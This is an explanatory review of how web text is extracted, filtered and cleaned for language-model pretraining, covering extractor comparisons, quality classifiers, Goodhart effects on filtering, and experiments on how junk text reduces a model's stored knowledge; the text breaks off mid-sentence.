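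Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to faulty scans of two papers from the 1950s. It probably also came from Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, because the Farsi word for "vegetative" differs by a single dot from the word for "scanning", and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.

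Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers and checked how the models continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. This is good evidence that the phrase was in the later models' training data, but GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and might have memorized a rare phrase that GPT-2 did not. The researchers consider Common Crawl the most likely source after comparing what is known about each model's data, but they could not inspect the training corpora.

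The evidence that models introduced the phrase into scientific papers is even weaker. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began to use AI for writing, but authors could also have copied it from one another or repeated the translation error. GPT-3 cannot be the source of the phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers, because OpenAI did not release the model until 2020.

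## What changes when boilerplate is stripped from pages?

Models do clearly better on benchmarks when an extractor has removed menus, footers and cookie notices from their training pages. The choice of extractor usually makes little difference to the average score, but it strongly affects which pages enter the corpus and can determine whether a model learns to read tables.

In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on four versions of Common Crawl's text. Training on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which still contains much of the boilerplate, gave an average score of 40.57% over nine benchmarks. Training on text from three popular extractors gave averages between 44.02% and 44.74%.

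*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of boilerplate more directly. The system uses a small language model to strip lines that are not main content, then keep, edit, delete or rewrite the rest. When the team skipped only the stripping, the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.273 to 0.228, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The corpus grew from 7.4 to 14.1 billion tokens, so the model spent nearly half its training on text that stripping would have removed. The model trained on the larger corpus made only about two passes over it, compared with four for the other model, so extra repetition cannot explain the drop.

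### How an extractor finds the main text

Suppose a cycling club's page about tyre pressure contains a menu of links, two paragraphs of advice, a table of pressures for riders of different weights, and a comment thread. In the thread, one member explains at length why wide tyres need less air, and another replies "Same here".

jusText divides the page into blocks and judges each by its length, how much of its text is links, and how many common words it contains, such as "the" and "of". The menu is all links, so jusText drops it. The paragraphs and the long comment pass. The table probably doesn't, because entries like "70 kg" and "65 psi" are short and contain no common words. "Same here" may also be too short.

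trafilatura combines many rules about the structure of a page and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText, when its own rules fail. It is meant to capture lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs, so the whole thread would probably survive. The table would become rows of cells separated by vertical bars, although trafilatura sometimes loses what is in the cells.

resiliparse applies fast, simple rules to the page's tags. It drops the menu if a tag identifies it as navigation, but may keep it if the site's designer used a generic tag. Each row of the table becomes a line of text with spaces between the entries, and both comments probably stay. This approach keeps more of everything. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, resiliparse found 74.5% of the test passages that belonged to the main content, compared with 69.5% for trafilatura. But it also let through 22.8%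 of the boilerplate passages, compared with 6.6%.

Corpus builders have mostly chosen among these tools for practical reasons, which Freeburg (2026) traces in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*. The Pile's builders chose jusText after looking at samples of its output. The DCLM team chose resiliparse because it was eight times faster than trafilatura and led to equally good benchmark scores. NVIDIA chose jusText for Nemotron-CC because it yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens. C4's builders started from Common Crawl's plain text and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. That rule removes most menus, but it also removes headings and would remove the whole table of tyre pressures.

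### Similar scores from different pages

Filters assess a page by its extracted text, so the same page can pass after one extractor and fail after another. A leftover menu may lower its quality score, while an extractor that removes too much may leave too little text to pass. This probably explains the overlap of only 39% between extractors in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. Li and colleagues also found that the differences were concentrated on particular websites. On about 27% of sites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages.

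The team therefore combined the three sets, keeping one version of each page. At the usual quality threshold, which admits the top 11% of pages, the combined set had 565 billion tokens, compared with 386 billion from resiliparse alone. Admitting the top 15% of pages from the other two extractors raised the total to 662 billion, 71% more than resiliparse alone. Some of these pages were near-duplicates that deduplicating each set separately had missed, and removing them reduced the gain to 58%.

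A model with 7 billion parameters scored 47.6 on a broad set of benchmarks when trained on the largest combination, and 47.4 when trained on resiliparse's pages alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, training on the combination gave a lower score, 50.8 compared with 52.9, so the extra pages may be slightly worse. Accepting weaker pages from resiliparse to get a similar amount of text gave a still lower MMLU score of 47.4. These are single training runs, and some of the differences could be noise.

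Extra text helps most when data is scarce. Li and colleagues simulated a shortage by training models with about 1 billion parameters on pages from a quarter of their usual pool. The model trained on resiliparse's pages went through them 15 times and scored 30.8, while the model trained on the largest combination went through its pages 8.7 times and scored 33.5. With the full pool, the scores were almost the same.

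### What the averages hide about tables and code

Li and colleagues then selected pages that contained data tables and ran them through each extractor. They mixed the extracted text with ordinary web text in a ratio of one to four, trained 7-billion-parameter models on it, and tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables. In a separate experiment, they added pages containing code during the cooldown, the last part of training, and tested how well the models wrote short programs in five programming languages. The first column below shows results for models trained on ordinary web text alone.

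| Extractor | General benchmarks | Table questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| trafilatura | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| No added table or code pages | – | 1.1 | 22.5 |

The differences in general scores could be due to chance. The gap on table questions is much larger, and resiliparse stayed ahead whether the test presented its tables with spaces, in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and tables) or in other formats. It also stayed ahead when trafilatura extracted the ordinary web text instead.

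jusText's poor result is easy to explain, because a model cannot learn to read tables from pages that have lost them. trafilatura's is more surprising. On a page about a Pokémon, it lost most of a table's contents, while resiliparse kept them but garbled some numbers, turning an attack's power of 20 into "02020". Garbled rows may still be more useful than empty ones. Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of missing cells from that of formatting, or from differences in the text around the tables.

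Adding good tables late in training can also help a model. The original DCLM model scored 5.0 on table questions and Meta's Llama 3 scored 29.3, although the two were about equal on general benchmarks. When the team repeated the DCLM model's cooldown with resiliparse's table pages included, its table score rose to 22.7. Its general score fell from 56.0 to 53.7, but a weighted average of the old and new models' parameters recovered most of that loss and still scored 22.4 on tables.

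The coding results are less clear. jusText tends to remove blocks of code because they contain few common words, so a programming tutorial can lose every example it discusses. Adding code pages processed with jusText gave worse coding results than adding no code pages. trafilatura keeps more code but removes line breaks and indentation, which are part of Python's syntax. Even so, the model trained on trafilatura's output scored slightly higher in Python than the one trained on resiliparse's, 28.0 compared with 26.7, perhaps because at least a quarter of the training text was properly formatted source code. When the team trained models from scratch instead, none of the three versions of the code pages improved the coding score.

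### Extractors that use a language model

MinerU-HTML, an extractor from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replaces most of the rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *AICC*). A program first deletes scripts and styling, divides the page into blocks and shortens the long ones. The model reads this simplified page and can only label each block "main" or "other", so it cannot invent text. The program then copies the "main" blocks from the original page in full.

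Running the model on every page would take too much GPU time. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same laboratory on a nearly identical system, reports a speed of about three pages a second on one GPU. At that speed, Common Crawl's 300 billion pages would take about 3,000 years of GPU time. Ma and colleagues therefore group pages built from the same template, run the model on one page in each group, and turn its decisions into rules for the rest. They estimate that the 300 billion pages form about 1.2 billion groups, which would reduce the GPU time to about 12 years.

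Ma and colleagues ran MinerU-HTML and trafilatura on the same two crawls, then applied identical filters and deduplication. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each version. The MinerU-HTML model averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks and the trafilatura model 49.74%. Most of the lead came from general knowledge, where it was 1.93 points, compared with 0.49 in reasoning and 0.35 in reading comprehension. *Dripper* gives the same figures to the second decimal place, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment.

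The extractor's builders ran this comparison themselves, and the lead is not much larger than ordinary fluctuation. The MinerU-HTML model was ahead of the trafilatura model at 14 of 15 checkpoints, but it briefly fell behind when its score dropped 0.82 points between one checkpoint and the next. Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system, found almost no advantage when they ran Dripper and the three rule-based extractors on the same pages and applied the same cleaning rules. At 400 million parameters, the best and worst of the four were 0.019 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1.4 billion, all four were within 0.003 of each other. The benchmarks in both studies mostly test general abilities, so a benefit for tables or code could easily go undetected.

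There is better evidence that the new extractors find the main text more accurately, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. On the laboratory's own benchmark, MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 out of 1 for overlap with the text that human annotators had selected, and trafilatura scored 0.64. On an older collection of pages from other researchers, MinerU-HTML scored 0.80 and trafilatura 0.78. *WCXB* reports 0.83 for MinerU-HTML and 0.79 for trafilatura, but 0.86 for another system, rs-trafilatura.

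The disagreement is partly about what counts as main content. The laboratory's annotators included user comments and left out usernames and timestamps. On forums and similar pages, Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.52 to 0.58 for the three rule-based extractors and 0.85 for Dripper.

Accuracy of this kind is also a poor predictor of how useful the text is for training. Ma and colleagues scored how well each extractor preserved the structure of tables, and resiliparse scored only 0.02, compared with 0.34 for trafilatura. Yet Li and colleagues' models learned much more from resiliparse's tables. An extractor that replaces the grid with spaces gets a low structure score, even if all the numbers are still there.

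### Cleaning line by line

Some boilerplate survives any extractor, and a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents cannot remove a single bad line. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025, *FinerWeb-10BT*) looked for such lines in FineWeb, which had already been through trafilatura and several filters. They had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents. After some manual corrections, 86% of the lines were labelled clean. Formatting problems and errors made up 4.0%, bibliographic references 2.7%, promotional text and spam 2.2%, and navigation 1.0%.

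The team trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to clean 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, removing 8% of the data with a lenient threshold and 25% with a strict one. They then trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original data and five on each cleaned version. The models trained on cleaned data took about 32% fewer training steps to match the best score of those trained on the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a short description.

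The repeated runs make it unlikely that this result was luck, but the models were tiny and answered only about 31% of questions correctly, when guessing among the four endings would give 25%. The test also favours ordinary prose, so removing patent numbers and reference lists could raise the score even if the model lost useful knowledge. The team did not compare its cleaning with deleting the same number of lines at random, so the results don't show how much the choice of lines mattered.

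Yu and colleagues found that editing within pages helped less than the initial stripping. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.4% without the editing and by 16.6% without the stripping. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the obvious boilerplate. Line-level cleaning may still save pages that other filters would reject. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) cuts eleven kinds of boilerplate lines for this reason, but it discards a document if the cuts remove more than 5% of its tokens.

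### Tone, advertising and formatting

Nearly all these experiments scored models on short answers, multiple-choice questions or small programs. A model could do equally well on such tests and still write more like an advertisement. For example, resiliparse lets through over three times as much boilerplate as trafilatura, yet the two lead to similar average scores. None of the studies counted how often the models produced sales language or cookie notices. Henriksson and colleagues removed promotional lines but tested only on HellaSwag. Extractors that keep more comment threads give a model more arguments, jokes and insults to learn from, but the studies did not test whether this affects its honesty, politeness or attitudes.

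Formatting has received slightly more attention. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that chatbots' prose reflects the large amount of Markdown in their training text. The argument relies partly on what corpora contain, but by the paper's own account, nobody has published precise figures for how much of that text is Markdown.

Freeburg tested five pretrained models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. Deleting a heading made the text after it harder for the models to predict, but writing the heading in a different notation made no difference. Pretrained models given prose without headings almost never added any. The headings and bullet points in chatbots' answers may therefore come more from post-training than from the web pages used in pretraining.

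## What do quality filters select for?

Rule-based filters favour pages that look like ordinary paragraphs. Quality classifiers favour pages that resemble the examples their builders chose, and a page can resemble those examples in style or subject as much as in usefulness. Both kinds of filter can raise benchmark scores, but a stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model.

### Rules that look for ordinary prose

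Many corpora still use filtering rules from two projects. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues wrote one set for C4 because most of Common Crawl's text was gibberish or boilerplate, and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). DeepMind wrote the other set for its model Gopher and described it in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The table lists some rules from each set, with examples of good text they can remove.

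| Rule | Project | Defect it targets | Legitimate text it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | C4 | menus and fragments | headings, table rows, many lines of verse |
| Remove pages that contain "lorem ipsum" | C4 | placeholder text | an article on the history of typesetting |
| Remove pages that contain a curly bracket | C4 | stray program code | many programming tutorials |
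| Remove lines that contain "Javascript" | C4 | warnings to switch JavaScript on | sentences about the language |
| Remove pages on which over 30% of lines are repeats | Gopher | repetitive text with little information | songs with a long chorus |
| Remove pages with more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | Gopher | keyword spam and strings of symbols | a list of hashtags for an event |
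| Remove pages without at least two common words, such as "the" and "of" | Gopher | supposedly English pages with no coherent English | price lists |

The Gopher team kept a page only if it had 50 to 100,000 words and at least 80% of them contained a letter. They also checked for repetition in 13 ways. For example, they removed a page if its most frequent two-word phrase made up more than 20% of its characters. They suspected that repetitive training text was one reason models repeat themselves.

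C4's rules would delete a barber's price list made up of twelve lines like "Haircut £18", because no line ends in a punctuation mark. The page also fails three of Gopher's rules, because it has only 24 words, half of them contain no letter, and none is on Gopher's list of common words. A villanelle, a 19-line poem in which two lines each occur four times, also breaks a Gopher rule, because six of its lines (32%) repeat an earlier one, which is just over the limit. C4's rules would keep only the poem's lines that end a sentence.

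Some of these rules affect far more pages than others. In a sample of English websites, *AboutMe* (2024) found that Gopher's repetition rules affected 13.4% of pages, the rule against lines ending in an ellipsis 1.1%, the symbol rule 0.1%, and a rule against pages made almost entirely of bullet points 0.04%.

The crude punctuation rule worked surprisingly well. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus in the same series as Dolma 3, compared filters by training models with 1.2 billion parameters. Removing paragraphs without end punctuation worked better than applying either the full C4 rules or the full Gopher rules, and combining it with the Gopher rules worked best. The punctuation rule flagged 22.7% of the text, compared with 15.2% for the Gopher rules. However, the tests consisted largely of ordinary prose, so they would barely detect the loss of poems and price lists.

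More recent projects apply the rules selectively. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, uses the punctuation rule to trim pages but not to reject them, because leftover boilerplate made many valid pages fail. *FLUX* keeps Gopher's thresholds and adds others, including a 15% limit on digits, which the barber's list would also exceed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) points out that rules like the list of common English words also need changing for other languages.

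### How a classifier chooses pages

To build a classifier filter, developers first collect documents they consider good and a similar number of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into numbers, for instance by counting words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier learns which features separate the two groups, then scores every page in the corpus from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the page is to have come from the good group. The developers keep the top-scoring pages, often the top 10%.

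None of these steps checks whether a page is accurate. The classifier learns only what distinguishes the good examples from the other documents, so the choice of good examples largely determines which pages it selects.

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter with well-edited text and popular linked pages as examples of good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt that filter with equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The DCLM team instead took its good examples, half of the filter's roughly 400,000 training documents, from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

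To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, because running Llama 3 on the whole corpus would cost too much.

| Filter | Model for a good page | What it usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked on Reddit | about 1.3% of the data |
| DCLM | synthetic answers, simple explanations on Reddit | top 10% of pages left after rules and deduplication |
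| FineWeb-Edu | pages that Llama 3 rated as educational | pages that score at least 3 out of 5 |

In the DCLM experiments, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on data with and without the classifier filter. They averaged each model's scores on 22 tests, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The classifier raised the average from 27.5 to 30.2. Six other methods scored between 26.1 and 29.2. Selecting pages by how likely other pages were to link to them scored lowest, below using no extra filter.

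The examples of good text used to train the classifier also made a large difference. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with DCLM's examples, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone and 34.7 with the Reddit links alone. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, scored 36.9. That model used a different selection of pages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier trained on badly chosen examples can be worse than none.

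DCLM's examples may do well partly because they are questions and answers, like most of the tests. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because removing passages that overlapped with MMLU, a test of academic subjects, did not lower a model's score on it.

### School subjects or everyday reasoning

Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared the two newer filters directly in *SmolLM2*. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another on the same amount of DCLM's corpus, and a third on a mix of the two that was 60% FineWeb-Edu.

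| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60/40 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu led on all three school-style tests and DCLM on all three tests of everyday reasoning. Their averages were 51.6 and 51.5, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the choice didn't matter. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but the pattern matches what the two classifiers select for.

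Ben Allal and colleagues also used this technique to build narrower filters, changing the instructions to select different kinds of text. For computer code, they had Llama 3 rate how educational and well documented each file was. Filtering cut the Python data from 50.6 to 21.8 billion tokens and raised the score on a Python test from 20.7 to 25.6. For mathematics, they looked for step-by-step reasoning at school level. They applied this filter to an existing collection of mathematical web pages, which had already been through a similar classifier with different instructions. The pages it kept gave better results than the whole collection.

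### Better scores, worse prediction of the good examples

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier helps by finding more text like the good examples, using five different sets of examples. For each set, they trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a web corpus, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition.

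Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter were finding text like the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. The models kept improving at this only when the good examples were the ARC-Easy questions themselves. With the other four sets of good examples, prediction improved at first and then got worse. With two of those sets, the strictest filters left models worse at predicting them than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

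The reason lies in what the score measures. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents, gives a page x the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here p_good is the probability of finding such a page among the good examples, and p_web is the probability of finding one on the ordinary web. A page therefore scores highly if pages like it are much more common among the good examples than on the web, even if they are fairly rare in both.

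Suppose chatty answers make up 40% of the good examples and 20% of web pages, while worked science explanations make up 10% of the good examples and 0.1% of web pages. The chatty answers score 0.67 and the explanations 0.99. A strict filter keeps the explanations and drops the chatty answers, although chatty answers are four times as common among the good examples. A model trained on the filtered pages gets better at predicting explanations but worse at predicting chatty answers, and its average loss on the good examples can rise.

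In effect, the classifier filters the good examples too. To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

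The team also tried a method that selects web pages to match the good examples as a whole. When the good examples came from OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, this method made models better at predicting them but led to lower test scores than the classifier did.

In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the "high-quality" set. That set was itself the 20% of the web corpus that an earlier classifier had ranked highest. The experiment therefore shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web pages are better than carefully edited text.

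The DCLM results provide some evidence for that stronger conclusion. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of one trained on an early version of DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.5.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, but their results only partly support this. With most sets, accuracy kept rising as the filter was tightened to keep only a small top-scoring share of pages. If removing bad pages were the whole explanation, accuracy should have stopped rising once they were gone. Some of the gain probably comes from selecting text that resembles the tests.

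They also propose a stricter definition of quality, under which training on better text should help a model predict even the worse text, because the model learns faster from clean examples. Training on less scrambled text usually helped in this way when they scrambled the words of some documents, but training on pages with higher classifier scores did not. Models trained on pages with middling scores even predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

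### A preference for Wikipedia's style

A classifier can also learn accidental features of its examples. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them used length as a sign of quality. The bias remained after they removed the long documents from OpenOrca, and disappeared only when they also made the ordinary examples similarly short.

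Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether quality classifiers are biased towards style. They took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and instructed a language model to rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article while preserving the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

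The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the averages from the other two rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one high enough for inclusion in the corpus. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

This is good evidence of style bias, since the rewritten pages were supposed to contain the same information. But some of the increase may be deserved, because a clearer page can be more educational, and the rewriting model may have left out distracting material or made small additions. The researchers did not train models on the two versions, so the effect on a model's own writing is unknown.

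Part of the bias may come from the language model that supplied the original ratings. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria as Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. Human ratings would not necessarily make a better filter, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data.

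### When stricter filtering lowers scores

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, gave an early warning about strict filters. He used a classifier like GPT-3's, with pages linked on Reddit as the good examples. GPT-3's method has no fixed cut-off. It compares each score with a random number, so that a few low-scoring pages get through. A page with score s stays in the corpus with probability

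$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

A higher α makes the filter stricter. At α = 8, a page with a score of 0.9 has a 47% chance of staying and a page with a score of 0 has a 0.4% chance. Gao tried six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. For each setting, he trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the filtered text, so the amount of text was the same however strict the filter was.

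In Gao's tests, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but on almost all 13 the strictest filter did not produce the best model. GPT-3's filter was stricter than any that Gao tested.

Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people select for the measure. Suppose a page's score S is its true quality Q plus an independent error E, and that both follow a bell curve around zero. Among pages with a given score, the average quality is

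$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, S$$

If quality and scoring error vary equally across pages, pages that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better in quality. The other point comes from scoring error, such as credit for a superficial resemblance to pages popular on Reddit.

This simple version cannot fully explain Gao's result, because average quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Something else must lower performance, such as the loss of whole kinds of useful text. Gao tested for this by measuring how much of the filtered text resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Accuracy on related tasks also fell, but only at stricter settings, so the lost text may be only part of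 the explanation.

Later results show that the best setting depends on the classifier and the tests. When the classifier was trained on DCLM's examples, models trained on the top 10% of pages scored 41.0 on the 22 main tests, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Stricter filtering helped in that range even though the rules and deduplication had already removed most pages. On all 53 tests, however, the top 10% and top 15% were practically equal, at 21.4 and 21.5.

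A strict filter also leaves less text to train on, an effect Gao's design deliberately excluded. Developers can make up for the loss by repeating the remaining text. Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus could work better than a single pass over a corpus ten times larger that contained it, provided they adjusted the training settings.

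That advantage may disappear with much more compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it separately. The loosest kept 50.4% of the text, and the strictest, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version until further training stopped helping or they ran out of compute. They measured the models' loss on three other collections of text, including FineWeb-Edu.

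The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. But the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the larger models had to repeat them many times. The experiment therefore shows more about the effect of running out of text than about the value of each page to a developer who has plenty.

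Mohri and colleagues then compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. At a billion parameters, unfiltered text produced better models after about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten through the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. They extrapolated that, for a corpus of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

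This estimate extrapolates the trend to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. A small random sample also contains few of the many duplicates in the full Common Crawl, and the team did not measure how these duplicates would affect the result. They still expect filtering to help at ordinary budgets.

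## What does junk text do to a model's knowledge, reasoning and conduct?

Junk in the training text can make a model learn far fewer facts from the useful text around it. In one experiment, junk made up of random facts about invented people cut the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of up to 20. In another, training finished chatbots on a small set of short, popular posts from Twitter (now X) made them reason less well and, in some cases, comply more readily with harmful requests. Neither kind of junk is the same as a broken or templated page, so the results apply to such pages only by analogy.

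### Counting the facts a model stores

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' knowledge using invented biographies. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, then turned these details into sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." A model cannot guess random details from general knowledge, so it has to store them.

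The amount of knowledge can then be measured in bits. Picking one of 200 possible birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and one person's details come to 47.6 bits in all. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies and estimated from their predictions how much they had stored:

$$\text{capacity ratio} = \frac{\text{bits of knowledge stored}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

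An exposure is one encounter with a fact during training, in the same words or different ones. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about four million people.

The team then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people in the same format. Each of these people appeared at most once or twice on average, so the models learned almost nothing about them. The table converts the reported losses into approximate bits per parameter for the useful biographies.

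| Other text in training | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million other people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million other people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 other people, over and over | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
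| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

More exposures reduced the damage but did not remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare every junk run with a junk-free run at 100 exposures, and on that basis the loss at 1,000 exposures is only 1.3 times. Compared with a junk-free run at 1,000 exposures, the loss is about 2.6 times. The junk run with 1,000 exposures also took 80 times as much training as the junk-free run with 100.

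The useful facts kept their full number of exposures in all these runs, because the team trained for eight times as long when it added junk. A developer with a fixed training budget could not train for longer, so if junk took up seven eighths of the budget, a fact that would have had 100 exposures would have only 12 or 13. The experiment therefore does not measure the simplest harm of junk, which is that it displaces better text.

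### Why repetitive junk did less harm

When the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. The details of 1,000 people come to only about 50,000 bits, so a model can learn them early in training. After that, it predicts the junk well, and the junk changes its parameters very little. The details of 100 million people come to about 5 billion bits, far more than a small model can hold. The model predicts each new biography poorly, so its parameters change, but the change does almost nothing to help it predict the next one.

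*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a more formal account of how text competes for space in a model, treating training as a way of allocating limited capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. If a collection of facts makes up a small share of the training text, storing one of them hardly lowers the average loss, and the model does better by improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. The facts become worth storing only when their share or the model's size passes a threshold. Below that threshold, a developer can get more knowledge into the model by discarding some of the facts at random, because the rest then appear more often.

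The harm also seems to depend on how much of the model's capacity the junk can absorb. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the useful biographies made up one eighth of the text with either kind of junk, but only the varied junk did harm, so their small share cannot fully explain the loss. The experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues on exact repeats fit this too, since very small repeated pools did less harm than larger ones.

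A cookie notice that appears on a million web pages resembles the repetitive junk. Templated product pages that each list a different serial number are closer to the varied junk, and Allen-Zhu and Li give such serial numbers as an example of information not worth learning. But the junk biographies were dense with random details and looked exactly like the useful text. Product pages are mostly predictable wording and look little like encyclopedia articles, so the 20-fold loss is probably close to a worst case.

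### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the models stored as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. The training included no explicit signal that the token marked useful text. Junk still made up seven eighths of the tokens, so most of the original loss cannot have come from junk using up the model's capacity.

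The token probably helped because it let the models treat the two groups differently. Without it, the words "was born on" may precede a date the model could have stored or one it could not have learned. The junk trains the model to spread its probability over all possible dates, which also weakens its predictions for people in the useful biographies. When the token marks those biographies, the model can learn their specific dates and still spread its probability on unmarked text.

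*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes the general case with a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, a model has to judge from the text so far how likely each source is. If it gives Wikipedia a probability of w, its best prediction for the next word is a weighted average:

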